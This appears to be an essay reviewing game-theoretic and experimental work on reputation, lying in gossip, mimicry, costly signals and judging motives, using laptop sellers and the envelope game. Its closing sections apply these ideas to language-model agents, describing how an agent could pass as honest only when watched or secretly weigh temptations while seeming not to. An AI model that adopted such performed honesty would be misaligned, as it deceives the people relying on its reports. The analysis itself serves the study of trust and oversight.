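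*Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which gossip again largely matched observed behaviour. But when students had a fixed number of reputation points to share out and the points were worth money, they spoke less well of people with high scores. Samu and colleagues also cite dice-rolling experiments in which people could lie for money without being caught, but lied less than a purely selfish person would. Some people may therefore gossip truthfully because they are reluctant to lie, a motive that neither Számadó and colleagues' simulation nor Wu and colleagues' model includes.

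### Which liars end with good names?

In Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm's *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2022), agents gossip in pairs about the honesty of a third agent or of one of the pair. Each agent lies at a fixed rate and tries to appear honest. Listeners estimate how often an agent tells the truth from how many of its statements they think were honest and how many they think were lies. An agent with 8 apparently honest statements and 2 apparent lies gets an estimate of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%.

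Agents can give themselves away in two ways. First, most of them "blush" at one lie in ten, and the listener then knows for certain that they are lying. Second, an agent may confess by honestly describing itself as less truthful than the listener had thought. The listener believes this, since a liar would have claimed to be better, and lowers its opinion of the speaker.

Liars start from what they think the listener already believes and shift it slightly in the direction they want. Ordinary listeners distrust surprising statements, so they are more likely to believe a small distortion of their own opinion than an invention. Agents also lie in favour of friends, meaning those who speak well of them, and against enemies.

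Enßlin and colleagues ran 100 simulations with three agents. One told the truth 97% of the time, one told it 80% of the time, and the third lied most of the time. When all three used ordinary strategies, the frequent liar's reputation averaged about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it lied in every statement instead, its reputation doubled to 0.4.

Confessions explain most of this difference. An agent that always lies blushes ten times in 100 statements, only two or three times more than one that lies in 75 of them. But the agent that always lies never confesses. In one run with less sceptical listeners, the frequent liar began with a high reputation, then confessed twice to the same listener. That listener repeated the news to the third agent four times, and the liar's reputation never recovered.

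Some liars did better still by choosing whom they talked to and whom they talked about. The most successful on average flattered the agents with the worst reputations, who tended to be frequent liars and returned the praise. Another kind praised itself to the agent with the best reputation. Its average reputation was no better than that of a liar without this tactic, but it was ten times as likely to achieve a reputation above 0.95. In the larger groups of four and five agents, a liar that never blushed and attacked its enemies had the highest average reputation.

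Repeated exaggeration can also overcome a listener's scepticism. Listeners judge how surprising a claim is by comparing it with the last ten they heard. In one simulation, an agent kept telling sceptical listeners that it was almost perfectly honest. At first they trusted it less, but after five rounds they had grown used to extreme claims and began to believe it. The most sceptical listener was affected most. The effect eventually wore off, and honest conversation among the listeners partly protected them.

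The most truthful agent's reputation averaged about 0.65, well below its true honesty of 0.97, and in some runs it stayed near 0.3. The agent said what it believed even when the group believed something else, so listeners took its disagreement for lying. A liar can avoid this by repeating the listener's own opinion with a small change.

Honesty still helped, since even the agent that always lied averaged only 0.4, while the two more truthful agents had averaged 0.65 to 0.7 in the ordinary runs. Enßlin and colleagues present their results as possible scenarios, because the outcomes vary widely from run to run and depend on assumptions they chose for convenience. The agents also never change their strategies, so successful liars don't become more common. Each agent lies at a fixed rate regardless of the risk, so none of them tells the truth only as long as honesty benefits it.

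Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues (2022), in *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation*, repeated the exercise with 50 ordinary agents whose honesty ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Agents that knew one another usually judged each other's honesty to within about 0.1. The group as a whole, however, tended to underrate agents that told the truth more than about 35% of the time and overrate those that told it less often. The worst liars had better reputations than agents that told the truth about 8% of the time, again because they almost never confessed.

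The most dishonest agents also ended up among the best informed. Other agents could not work out what these liars believed, so they could not tailor lies to them. Knowing more about everyone else then helped the liars make their own lies believable.

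## When agents can choose their partners, do honest ones win or good imitators?

A bad reputation hurts a liar only if others act on it. In the basic donation game, they can only refuse to help when chance pairs them with the liar. Agents in a market can also choose a different partner, so agents that offer the same thing have to compete for partners.

Biologists call such competition among animals and plants a biological market. Noë and Hammerstein helped introduce the idea in the early 1990s, when most explanations of cooperation relied on repeated games between two players who could not leave each other. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that the peacock's train makes sense only because many males display to choosy females, so nobody would try to explain it by locking one peacock and one peahen in a pen. Choice can also limit cheating where there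 are no courts or contracts. Some plants, for example, feed the larvae of the insects that pollinate them but abort any fruit in which an insect has laid too many eggs.

### Competing for partners

When agents choose the most generous partner available, each has to be more generous than its rivals to be chosen. The biologist Gilbert Roberts named this competitive altruism. Suppose a regular customer is worth 100 to a seller. If the customer has nowhere else to go, the seller may keep it with favours worth 10. If an identical seller opens next door, the two can outbid each other until the favours are worth nearly 100.

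Experiments with people partly support this. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* describes one by Barclay and Willer, in which two players could each donate up to $10 before a third player joined one of them. The two gave more when the third player could choose between them than when the third player only saw what they gave. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports no such increase in a later experiment, possibly because being chosen was worth less. The chosen player in Barclay and Willer's experiment went on to a game with new money, while the chosen player in the later one could receive nothing if the new partner decided not to trust them.

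Partner choice may also encourage truthful gossip, which brought speakers no benefit in Számadó and colleagues' simulation. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* reports an experiment in which cooperation rose when players could be chosen, and cooperators sent more honest messages than defectors. Players also distanced themselves from a report more often when they were lying.

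Honesty is only one reason to choose a partner. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* notes that the best partners are both able and willing to help. A dishonest seller may therefore win customers from an honest one by offering better laptops.

Partner choice has a different effect on help that nobody sees. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, models two agents that cooperate round after round, with probability w that the partnership survives each round. The partnership is worth (b − c)/(1 − w) to each of them. Before one round, an agent can pay a to raise its partner's chance of surviving by Δw, perhaps by quietly correcting an error that might bankrupt it. If the partner drops out anyway, the agent finds an equally good replacement with probability f.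 Unseen help pays if

(1 − f)Δw(b − c)/(1 − w) > a.

Suppose b is 5, c is 1, w is 0.5 and Δw is 0.25. When no one is watching, helping is worth 2 to an agent that can't replace its partner, but only 0.2 to an agent with a 90% chance of finding a replacement. If others are watching and would stop cooperating with an agent that refused to help, helping is worth 6 to the first agent and 7.8 to the second. If a is 1, the second agent helps only when others are watching.

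Barclay warns that partner choice may therefore lead to superficial cooperation. But every agent in the model helps for its own gain, so the model doesn't show how an agent that cared about its partners would do.

### Conscience as an asset

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank argued that an honest agent could do better than a calculating one. His example is blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage when a deal depends on trust.

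Suppose an owner wants to open a shop in a distant city, where nobody can supervise the manager. An honest manager would earn 50 and make the owner 50. A dishonest one could steal 80 without leaving any evidence, and the owner would lose money. An owner who expects theft won't open the shop, so a manager known to be purely calculating earns nothing. A manager whose conscience rules out stealing earns 50 if the owner can recognise this. The calculating manager can't get the job by promising not to steal, because stealing would still pay better once hired.

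Here the market rewards real honesty, because the owner is paying for how the manager will behave when nobody is watching. But the owner needs some visible sign of that honesty. Frank proposed in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt provide one. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises his reasoning that emotions are hard to fake, and that people would stop relying on them if they were easy to copy.

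Honest agents and cheats coexist in Frank's model. If everyone is honest, nobody bothers to check for cheats, so any cheat who appears does well. If nearly everyone cheats, the few honest agents make the effort to find one another and benefit from working together.

The donation game can show when it is worth checking partners. Suppose helping gives the recipient b = 5 and takes c = 1 from the helper. Two honest partners who help each other each gain 4, while an honest agent that meets a mimic loses 1 and the mimic gains 5. If an honest agent can give up 1 to guarantee an honest partner, it gains 3 overall. If a share h of all agents are honest, dealing without checking brings an average of 4h − (1 − h) = 5h − 1, which is more than 3 only if h is above 80%.

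So when more than 80% of agents are honest, the honest agents don't check, and mimics earn more because they never incur c. Below 80%, all honest agents check, so mimics can deal only with one another and earn nothing. Selection therefore pushes the population back towards 80%. The share of mimics settles around k/b, where k is the cost of checking, so it would be 40% if k were 2. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of Frank's model, likewise concludes that there are more defectors when detection costs more.

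### How many mimics get through?

*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) analyses mimicry as a game of bluff, like poker. Mimics decide whether to pose as something they are not, as a minor does with a fake driving licence, and their targets decide how often to check.

Let d be the cost of a check, l the loss from accepting a mimic, and p the chance that a mimic passes a check. Checking a mimic saves l(1 − p) on average, so a check is worthwhile only if the share of mimics among apparently honest agents is above

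d/[l(1 − p)].

When buyers check some sellers but not others, the share of mimics settles at exactly this level. A higher share would lead buyers to check more, which would discourage mimics, and a lower share would have the opposite effect.

Suppose a check costs 5, accepting a mimic costs 100, and checks catch 80% of mimics. Then 6.25% of apparently honest sellers are mimics. This share doesn't depend on what mimics stand to gain, which instead changes how often buyers check. If a mimic gains 50 by passing, loses 50 if caught and has to spend 10 on its disguise, it breaks even when buyers check half of all sellers. If the gain from passing doubles to 100, buyers check three-quarters of them, and the share of mimics stays at 6.25%. In this range, mimicry falls when buyers have more to lose. If accepting a mimic costs 200, the share drops to about 3%.

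The share of mimics rises as they get better at imitation. If they learn to pass 80% of checks, their share rises to at least 25%, provided enough agents want to try mimicry. If they pass more than 95%, a check costs more than it saves even when every seller is a mimic, so buyers stop checking.

Most real tests reject some honest agents, although Fearon assumes they never do. Suppose a test passes 95% of honest agents and 20% of mimics, and a buyer applies it to 100 of each. The buyer accepts 95 honest agents and 20 mimics, so 83% of those accepted are honest. If mimics learn to pass 80% of the time, the buyer accepts 80 of them, and only 54% of those accepted are honest.

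More tests would help if mimics had to learn each one separately. Even then, bringing the honest share back to roughly 83% would take about nine independent tests of the weaker kind, and more than a third of honest agents would fail at least one of them. A mimic that has learned to pass one test has probably learned something about the others.

Whether honest agents do better than mimics also depends on how much an agent gains by cheating. Suppose every chosen agent receives help worth 5, and only the honest ones give up 1 to help in return. Honest agents pass the test 95% of the time, so they average 0.95 × 4, or 3.8, per test. Mimics at first pass 20% of the time and average 0.2 × 5, or 1. Once they learn to pass 80% of the time, they average 0.8 × 5, or 4, slightly more than honest agents. The two types do equally well when mimics pass 76% of the time.

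If honest agents pass with probability H and mimics with probability M, honest agents do better when

1 − M/H > c/b.

This has the same form as Nowak and Sigmund's threshold, q > c/b, except that the test's power to distinguish the two types replaces q, the chance of knowing a partner's record.

### Signs that are hard to fake

Mimics have no reason to copy a signal if they would lose more than they gain by it. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in the 1970s that signals are reliable because they handicap the sender. On this view, a peacock's heavy train shows that he is fit enough to survive with it. In 1990 Alan Grafen gave the idea a mathematical form, in which signalling harms a weak male more than a strong one. Számadó and colleagues later showed that an honest signal need not handicap its sender and can even benefit it, as long as senders face different trade-offs, so that a dishonest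 one would lose more than it gained by copying the signal.

A refund guarantee can distinguish honest sellers from imitators because it costs imitators more. Suppose that offering one on a $500 laptop earns a seller an extra $50 per sale. Buyers return 2% of an honest seller's laptops, so the guarantee costs that seller $10 per sale and leaves it $40 better off. A seller that misdescribes its laptops would get 40% of them back, pay out $200 per sale and lose $150 overall, so only the honest seller offers the guarantee. A $20 advertisement that brought in the same $50 would be worth buying for both, so buyers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

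The guarantee works only for faults that buyers discover. If a seller lies about how carefully the previous owner treated the machine and no buyer finds out, the seller pays no refunds for the lie, so the guarantee costs the liar no more than it costs an honest seller.

Some signs are reliable because they come from the trait itself. Hammerstein and Noë describe a Hawaiian squid that houses glowing bacteria, whose light hides the squid's silhouette from anything below. The squid defends itself chemically against bacteria that enter its body. The reaction that produces the light also disrupts these defences, so the bacteria can hardly resist them without glowing. The squid also gets rid of bacteria that stay dark, which it can do because it senses the light, the very service it wants. A buyer can't measure a seller's real honesty so directly, because that depends on what the seller does when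 unobserved.

Frank's argument requires human emotions to be similarly revealing. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and then play an unannounced prisoner's dilemma. The students cooperated in 66% of their decisions, and they predicted one another's choices no better than chance. Earlier research had linked crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face to selfishness, but these didn't predict defection either.

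Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) object in *We can see inside* that defectors have little reason to seem trustworthy before a game they don't expect. They combined six studies in which players knew about the game before they talked. Players predicted cooperation somewhat better than chance, with odds 2.19 times as high for cooperators as for defectors. At those odds, players who trusted 80% of cooperators would also trust about 65% of defectors. With c at 1 and b at 5, the two types would earn about the same.

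Past conduct is a better guide. Rossetti and colleagues conclude that people interpret it fairly accurately but often misjudge the significance of personal traits. For example, people trust those who judge moral questions by rules more than those who judge them by consequences, though the rule-followers are not necessarily more cooperative.

A sign that works now may also stop working. Manson and colleagues note that if a sign is hard for cheats to fake, selection favours any mutation that makes faking it easier. Collins doubts that emotions are very hard to fake even now, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may fail mainly because others hear about their cheating. If so, they are kept in check by reputation, which an agent that only acts honest for show can also earn.

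Language-model agents can't blush, and they can write an apology as easily as any other sentence. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes a similar point about AI companies. A company's public commitment to behave ethically signals ethical intent only if it reliably goes together with ethical conduct. Rosenstock suggests considering how hard it would be to send a signal without doing what it stands for. But a signal burdensome enough to be reliable may also be too burdensome for a company that has to keep up with its competitors.

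### The patient mimic

A mimic can also gain trust by behaving well for a long time. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another without knowing if it is a friend or an enemy. The other agent becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. An enemy will do this until it gains more by exploiting the trust it has built.

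Suppose a trusted adviser earns 10 per round and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its future earnings are worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, or 90 in total. If a single lie would end all trust, an enemy in this position tells the truth until a lie would gain it more than 90.

Honest advice is therefore evidence of the adviser's type only when much is at stake. Suppose a client thinks the adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and half of enemies would lie to gain 100. After one truthful report with that much at stake, the chance that the adviser is a friend rises to two-thirds. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) apply similar reasoning to promises. A player who keeps a promise that an opportunist would probably have broken is more likely to be honest.

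A buyer can start with small orders and increase them as trust grows. This exposes impatient mimics at little cost, but a patient one will wait for a large order before cheating. The risk also depends on who sets the stakes. Atakan et al. (2020) describe an investor who decides how much to save before taking advice, and an adviser who controls the stakes through the choice of investment opportunities. An enemy in the adviser's position could help to raise the stakes before cheating the investor.

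### Why reputations fade

Sobel's enemy may reveal itself with one large betrayal, but a performer can also lose its reputation slowly, through small lapses. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, model a long-lived player who deals with a series of short-lived ones, as a seller might meet a new customer each time. A committed seller is always careful, while an ordinary seller wants to maximise its profit and would earn more from any single sale by being careless. Customers see only the results, which are better on average when the seller was careful.

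Cripps and colleagues prove that an ordinary seller can't pass forever for one committed to being careful. If customers were sure that even an ordinary seller was always careful, they would blame any bad result on luck. Carelessness wouldn't hurt the seller's reputation, so an ordinary seller would be careless. In equilibrium, it must therefore be careless at least some of the time, and after enough sales customers can tell from the results which kind of seller it is.

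Suppose careful work turns out well 90% of the time and careless work 60% of the time. Customers are 99% sure that a seller is committed to careful work, and they expect an ordinary seller to be careless. After one bad result they are still 96% sure, so a seller with an excellent reputation risks little by a single lapse. But after about thirty careless sales, they would typically be 99% sure that the seller isn't committed.

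Closer monitoring can help an imitator keep its reputation. If customers could see exactly how carefully it worked, a single lapse would expose it. It might then never risk a lapse, and customers would never learn that it was an imitator.

An ordinary seller can still profit from a reputation that eventually fades. If the seller is patient enough, its average payoff from the start is close to what it would earn if it could commit to careful work. Later customers may do worse. In Cripps and colleagues' example, a customer who trusts a careful seller gets a payoff of 3, but one who expects carelessness and protects itself gets only 1.

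Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing customers' uncertainty about the seller, such as a chance that the seller's type will change. A shop may get a new owner, and a company may give its sales agent a new model or new instructions without telling customers. These changes can keep reputations relevant, but an old record may no longer describe the seller.

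The proof also requires that customers can eventually work out from the results how the seller behaves. A performer whose lies never show in the results can therefore keep its good name indefinitely.

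## What is gained by judging motives as well as acts?

Knowing a seller's motive helps a buyer predict how it will act under temptations that its record doesn't cover, especially much larger ones. Suppose two laptop sellers have each been truthful in 400 sales, and neither could have gained more than $50 by lying in any of them. One told the truth because it expected a lie to lose it $250 in later business. The other would not deceive a customer for any amount of money. A buyer now wants 200 laptops, and hiding a fault would gain the seller $5,000. The first seller will lie if it still expects to lose only $250 by doing so.

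An observer can estimate an agent's intentions from its earlier moves. In evolutionary models of repeated dilemmas by Han, Pereira and Santos, some players do this to predict an opponent's next move, then respond to the prediction. They did better than well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. But because these players infer intentions only from conduct, they can't distinguish two opponents that have always acted alike. To do that, an observer needs some evidence of how each opponent decided.

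People often have such evidence. A colleague who immediately agrees to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with a game. It credits the underlying idea to the biologist Robert Trivers, who advised in 1971 against trusting people who make amends for a misdeed out of self-interest, because the same motive may lead them to cheat when they are less likely to be caught.

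### The envelope game

In each round of the game, an agent can cooperate with a partner or defect. A sealed envelope contains the amount the agent would gain by defecting, which is usually low but sometimes high. The agent may look inside before deciding. The partner sees whether the agent looked and whether it cooperated, then ends the relationship or continues it. If the partner continues, another round follows with probability w.

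Cooperation gives the agent a and the partner b. Defection gives the partner a negative payoff, d, and gives the agent t<sub>low</sub> with probability p or t<sub>high</sub> with probability 1 − p, both greater than a. Hoffman and colleagues assume that pb + (1 − p)d is below zero, so the partner is better off not dealing with an agent that cooperates only when the temptation is low.

Suppose a is 1 and w is 0.8, so lasting cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to the agent. The temptation is 2 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. The partner gains 1 from each cooperative act and loses 10 from each defection. The table shows the agent's average total payoff against two kinds of partner.

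| Agent's strategy | Partner leaves if the agent looks | Partner leaves only if the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Look, but always cooperate | 1 | 5 |
| Look, and cooperate only when the temptation is 2 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Always defect | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If the partner doesn't mind the agent looking, the agent does best to look every time and defect when it finds a 10. The partner then loses 3.3 on average over the relationship. If the partner leaves as soon as the agent looks, an agent that looks will lose the relationship whatever it does next, so it might as well defect. Looking and defecting earns it 3.6 on average, so it does better to leave the envelope sealed and earn 5.

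Cooperation without looking is an equilibrium when

a/(1 − w) ≥ p·t<sub>low</sub> + (1 − p)·t<sub>high</sub>,

which here means that 5 must be at least 3.6. If agents look and still cooperate, the condition is

a/(1 − w) ≥ t<sub>high</sub>,

and 5 is less than 10. An agent that looks has to resist the largest temptation knowingly, while one that doesn't look only has to find the relationship worth more than the average temptation. With these payoffs, cooperation requires a continuation chance of at least 0.9 if agents look, but only about 0.72 if they don't.

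An agent that will cooperate regardless gains nothing by knowing what is in the envelope, so an agent that looks shows that it might defect. Its partner can therefore detect a dangerous agent before it does any harm. Judging by acts alone would take longer, since an agent that defects only when the envelope contains 10 has a 33% chance of cooperating five rounds in a row.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that even if no agent ever looks, watching for looking is worthwhile as long as there is even a small chance that one will. In the example, when an agent looks and defects for 10, a partner that leaves as soon as it sees the agent look loses 1.2 on average, while one that waits for a defection loses 3.3.

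Neither side has to reason any of this out. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations of agents and partners in which more successful strategies spread through learning or evolution. They ran the simulations from 10,000 random starting mixtures for each of 50 values of a. In some populations, agents ended up always defecting and partners almost always leaving, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. In others, every agent cooperated without looking, although only some of the partners objected to looking. With the payoffs in the table, at least 56% of partners must object, because otherwise an agent that looks would average more than 5.

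*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the same reasoning to a game played only once. People who don't look at the payoffs show that a high temptation won't sway them, which makes them more attractive partners.

### Does the game reward real honesty?

When the envelope holds 10, an agent that hasn't looked inside cooperates and gets less than it could have. It behaves as a truly honest agent would, and it prospers because partners trust it to. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that authentic altruism can evolve, meaning that people can come to help without expecting a reward, and would help even if there were none.

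Hoffman and colleagues extend the argument to being watched. In a variant of the game, the chance of another round varies, and the agent learns that chance only by looking. Agents may then gain trust by not considering whether anyone will be able to repay them. The hypocritical strategy in the model of public and private encounters does the reverse, because it depends on knowing which encounters are public. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated more with those who had helped a third party while believing that nobody would have a chance to reciprocate.

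An agent that doesn't look at each temptation is still sensitive to the average one. If the chance of a 10 doubles to 0.4, the average rises from 3.6 to 5.2, and defecting becomes more profitable than keeping a relationship worth 5. Hoffman and colleagues similarly expect love to survive a single temptation but not a lasting change in a person's alternatives, such as one brought by unexpected success. A buyer who trusts a seller because the seller doesn't calculate still needs to notice when the seller's business changes.

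The game also has cases in which motives don't matter. If w were 0.95, the relationship would be worth 20, and even an agent that looked would turn down 10. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who could cut you out of a deal but would lose a valuable partnership by doing so. Motives also matter less when defection does little harm. People also welcome some kinds of calculation. They want a politician to consider how many would die in a war, but not how the war would affect the politician's chances of re-election.

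Observers who judge character may still select for something other than honesty. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models agents who decide whether to contribute to a joint project and observers who then decide whom to trust. Patient agents are more likely both to contribute and to repay trust later, so a contribution is evidence of patience. A patient agent that behaves well only for show would also pass this test. None of the equilibrium conditions depend on how much the contribution benefits others, so a burdensome display of loyalty that helps nobody can earn trust in the same way.

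### Do people reward uncalculated help?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the theory in two experiments. Participants could help someone at a cost to themselves, and others then decided how far to trust them. In one experiment, participants chose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding. In the other, Jordan and colleagues measured how long participants took to decide. Participants were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who helped without calculating were trusted more than calculating helpers, and proved more trustworthy.

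One of these findings, from Jordan and colleagues, later failed to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested one result from each of 26 published studies. This result was among the 12 that didn't hold up, even though the new sample was 1,826, compared with 735 in the original.

Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, had more success with a similar design. They recruited 13,073 people in the United Kingdom for five experiments, each with about 1,306 pairs. Player A first learned that one person had trusted another with 10p, that the experimenter had tripled the money, and that the recipient had kept it all. A also had 10p and could give the victim 15p at a cost of between nothing and 10p, which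 A could check before deciding. In a separate experiment, A could pay to take 15p from the cheat.

Player B then chose how much of another 10p to send to A. The experimenter tripled this amount, and A chose how much to return. The amount sent measured B's trust and the share returned measured A's trustworthiness. In half the pairs, B could base the amount on whether A had checked the cost.

People checked the cost less often when B would know. The share who checked fell from 78% to 69% for helping and from 67% to 54% for punishing. The table shows how much trust each kind of player received and how much they returned.

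| Player A's decision | Share of B's money sent to A | Share A returned |
|---|---|---|
| Helped without checking | 63.4% | 48.7% |
| Helped after checking | 60.6% | 43.5% |
| Refused to help after checking | 29.8% | 21.3% |
| Refused to help without checking | 28.8% | 15.7% |
| Punished without checking | 48.8% | 46.1% |
| Punished after checking | 51.5% | 43.8% |
| Declined to punish after checking | 50.3% | 38.5% |
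| Declined to punish without checking | 51.6% | 42.5% |

Helpers who hadn't checked were more trustworthy, returning 5.2 percentage points more than those who had. Observers trusted them 2.8 points more, but this difference was not statistically significant. It was larger (5.6 points) and significant only among participants who had answered at least seven of eight comprehension questions correctly. Uncalculated help therefore seems to be a sign of trustworthiness that many observers miss or ignore.

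Whether someone helped mattered far more than how they decided. Helpers returned at least 22 points more than people who refused, whether or not they had checked, so an observer could learn most of what there was to know from the act alone.

Punishers who hadn't checked the cost of punishing earned no extra trust. They received slightly less money than punishers who had checked, but the difference wasn't significant, and neither was the difference in how much the two groups returned. In a further experiment, punishers decided about 8% faster when B would learn their decision time, but B trusted fast punishers no more than slow ones. Engeler and Raihani suggest that observers are unsure what to make of punishers, since punishment harms someone and may come from spite. Declining to punish is also ambiguous, because it may come from selfishness or from reluctance to do harm. Among people who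 declined, those who hadn't checked the cost returned significantly more than those who had, as one would expect if some of them would not have punished even for free.

The other two experiments tested whether observers care which consequences an agent calculates. A now knew the cost and could check how much the act would help the victim or hurt the cheat. If people want others to calculate harm to third parties, punishers who checked should have earned more trust. They received 48.4% of B's money, compared with 45.5% for those who hadn't checked, but this difference wasn't significant either. Observers also didn't clearly favour helpers who hadn't checked how much good they would do.

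None of these players could gain more than 30p by betraying B. According to the theory, motives should matter most when temptations are rare and very large, but the experiments did not test that case.

### Judging a gossiper's motives

A gossiper with a stake in what others believe may lie, so listeners have reason to judge its motives as well as its acts. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023), published in the Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation, examines how listeners should use that judgement. If a laptop seller spreads malicious rumours about a rival, a buyer could refuse to deal with that seller at all, or could ignore the rumours but still buy its laptops.

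The simulation has 200 agents, which start by cooperating about half the time. In each round they meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects depending on its opinion of the other. They then revise their opinions, and each makes two statements about its recent partners. Some groups gossip truthfully, reporting whether the target cooperated or defected. Others are malicious and always report that the target defected. Listeners judge whether a speaker is truthful or malicious. Their probability of being right is fixed within a run and ranges from 0 to 100% across runs. Each run lasts 10,000 rounds, and results are averaged over 100 runs.

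In the baseline version, listeners believe everything they hear and don't judge speakers. Truthful gossip keeps cooperation near its initial level and directs more of it to agents that cooperate in return. Malicious gossip destroys cooperation, because everyone hears that everyone else defects.

The other two versions differ in what happens to the speaker. With a single reputation, a listener becomes more willing to cooperate with a speaker it thinks is truthful and less willing to cooperate with one it thinks is malicious. Either way, it believes what it heard about the target. With separate reputations, each agent has one as a partner and another as a source. Judging a speaker malicious lowers only its reputation as a source, so the listener gives less weight to what it says but is still as willing to cooperate with it.

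| Type of gossip | Listeners' judgement of motives | Cooperation with a single reputation | Cooperation with separate reputations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Mostly right | Rises to 100% | Stays near 50% |
| Truthful | Mostly wrong | Collapses | Stays near 50% |
| Malicious | Always right | None | Stays near 50% |
| Malicious | Always wrong | About 35% | Collapses |

With a single reputation, groups of malicious gossipers cooperate about 35% of the time if listeners always mistake them for truthful, but not at all if listeners recognise the malice even some of the time. Each false report makes listeners less willing to cooperate with its target. Listeners who take the speaker for truthful also become more willing to cooperate with the speaker. Since every agent both gossips and is gossiped about, the goodwill it gains by gossiping partly makes up for what it loses when others gossip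 about it. When listeners recognise the malice, they think less of the speaker as well as the target.

High cooperation therefore does not prove that a group judges motives well. The mistaken groups cooperate because they reward liars for seeming honest, so a study that measured only cooperation would rank the less accurate listeners higher.

Keeping separate reputations for gossiping and cooperating protects a group from malicious gossip, as long as listeners recognise it. Listeners soon stop believing one another and rely on their own experience, which keeps cooperation near its initial level. But truthful gossip no longer raises cooperation to 100%, because gossiping honestly doesn't make others more willing to cooperate with the speaker. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* recommends that listeners cooperate more with those who seem to gossip honestly, and ignore gossip from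 those who seem malicious without refusing to cooperate with them.

This advice makes sense if an agent's gossip doesn't predict how it will behave as a partner, as in the simulation, where malicious gossipers start out just as cooperative as truthful ones. But a buyer may have good reason to distrust a seller that lies about its rivals, since it may also lie about its laptops. Similarly, Hoffman and colleagues suggest that women's rights activists may distrust a politician who supported gay marriage only once it was popular, even if that politician has always supported women's rights. How much a bad motive should count against an agent depends on how much that motive affects the agent's behavior in other activities.

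The agents' motives also never change, so the simulation can't show whether truthful or malicious gossip would spread. If listeners rewarded speakers who seemed well-meaning, malicious agents would gain by faking good motives, but none of these agents can learn to do that.

### Can an agent fake not looking?

Some people in Engeler and Raihani's experiments avoided looking at the cost of helping only because they had an audience. When B couldn't see how A decided, 22% of players didn't check the cost, and when B could, 31% didn't. If being observed never made anyone more likely to check, about three in ten of those who visibly refrained would have checked in private. They still gave up the information, which is all the envelope game requires. But a partner who expects everyone who visibly refrains to do the same in private will be wrong about many of them.

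It is worse for the partner if an agent can look in secret. The envelope game assumes that nobody can look while appearing not to, and its equilibrium depends on this. Return to the example in which the relationship is worth 5, and let r be the chance that the partner notices a look. An agent that looks in one round finds a 10 with probability 0.2 and takes it, which adds 2 on average. With probability 0.8 it finds a 2 and cooperates, earning 1 and keeping a future worth 4 if the partner hasn't noticed. Looking in secret therefore pays when

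2 + 0.8[1 + 4(1 − r)] > 5,

which means that r is below about 31%. Partners don't have to catch every look, but once agents can hide more than about two looks in three, cooperation without looking stops being an equilibrium.

People often show signs of deliberating. Hoffman and colleagues mention slower reactions, wider pupils, a faster heartbeat and the questions people ask. They consider visible deliberation a more realistic assumption than Frank's account of love as a visible commitment, because critics had objected that someone could be in love today and still defect tomorrow. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that people can't learn to display love while still considering what it would require them to give up.

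As with the refund guarantee, the difference in what each type gives up offers some protection. An agent that would cooperate anyway loses nothing by leaving the envelope sealed. An agent that would defect for 10 gives up 2.8, because it would earn 5 by not looking but could earn 7.8 by looking if its partner didn't mind. This difference exists only if the agent really goes without the information. An agent that has already looked in secret gives up nothing more by appearing not to have looked.

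The most reliable safeguard may be to keep the agent from knowing how much is at stake until it has committed. A buyer could ask a laptop seller to commit to disclosing every fault before telling it whether the order is for one laptop or 200. The seller can't secretly take the order size into account if it doesn't know it. Once the seller does know, though, the buyer needs some way to enforce the commitment or discover a breach.

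Without such safeguards, a language-model agent could easily pretend it hadn't looked. A fast reply is weak evidence that it didn't look, since the agent's owner can choose how long it takes to answer. If the agent queries an outside service about how much a customer is likely to spend, the request may leave a record, but a trading partner can't normally see a calculation made inside the model. Whether anyone else can read motives inside the model is a separate question.

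A capable agent may also be unable to avoid looking at what it would gain by lying. A seller that receives an order for 200 laptops can tell how much it stands to gain, and if the order comes in a private message, it can guess that nobody else is watching. A buyer therefore can't rely on the agent being unaware of the temptation, and needs to know what it will do when it is aware.

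## Can scrutiny of motives make agents less honest?

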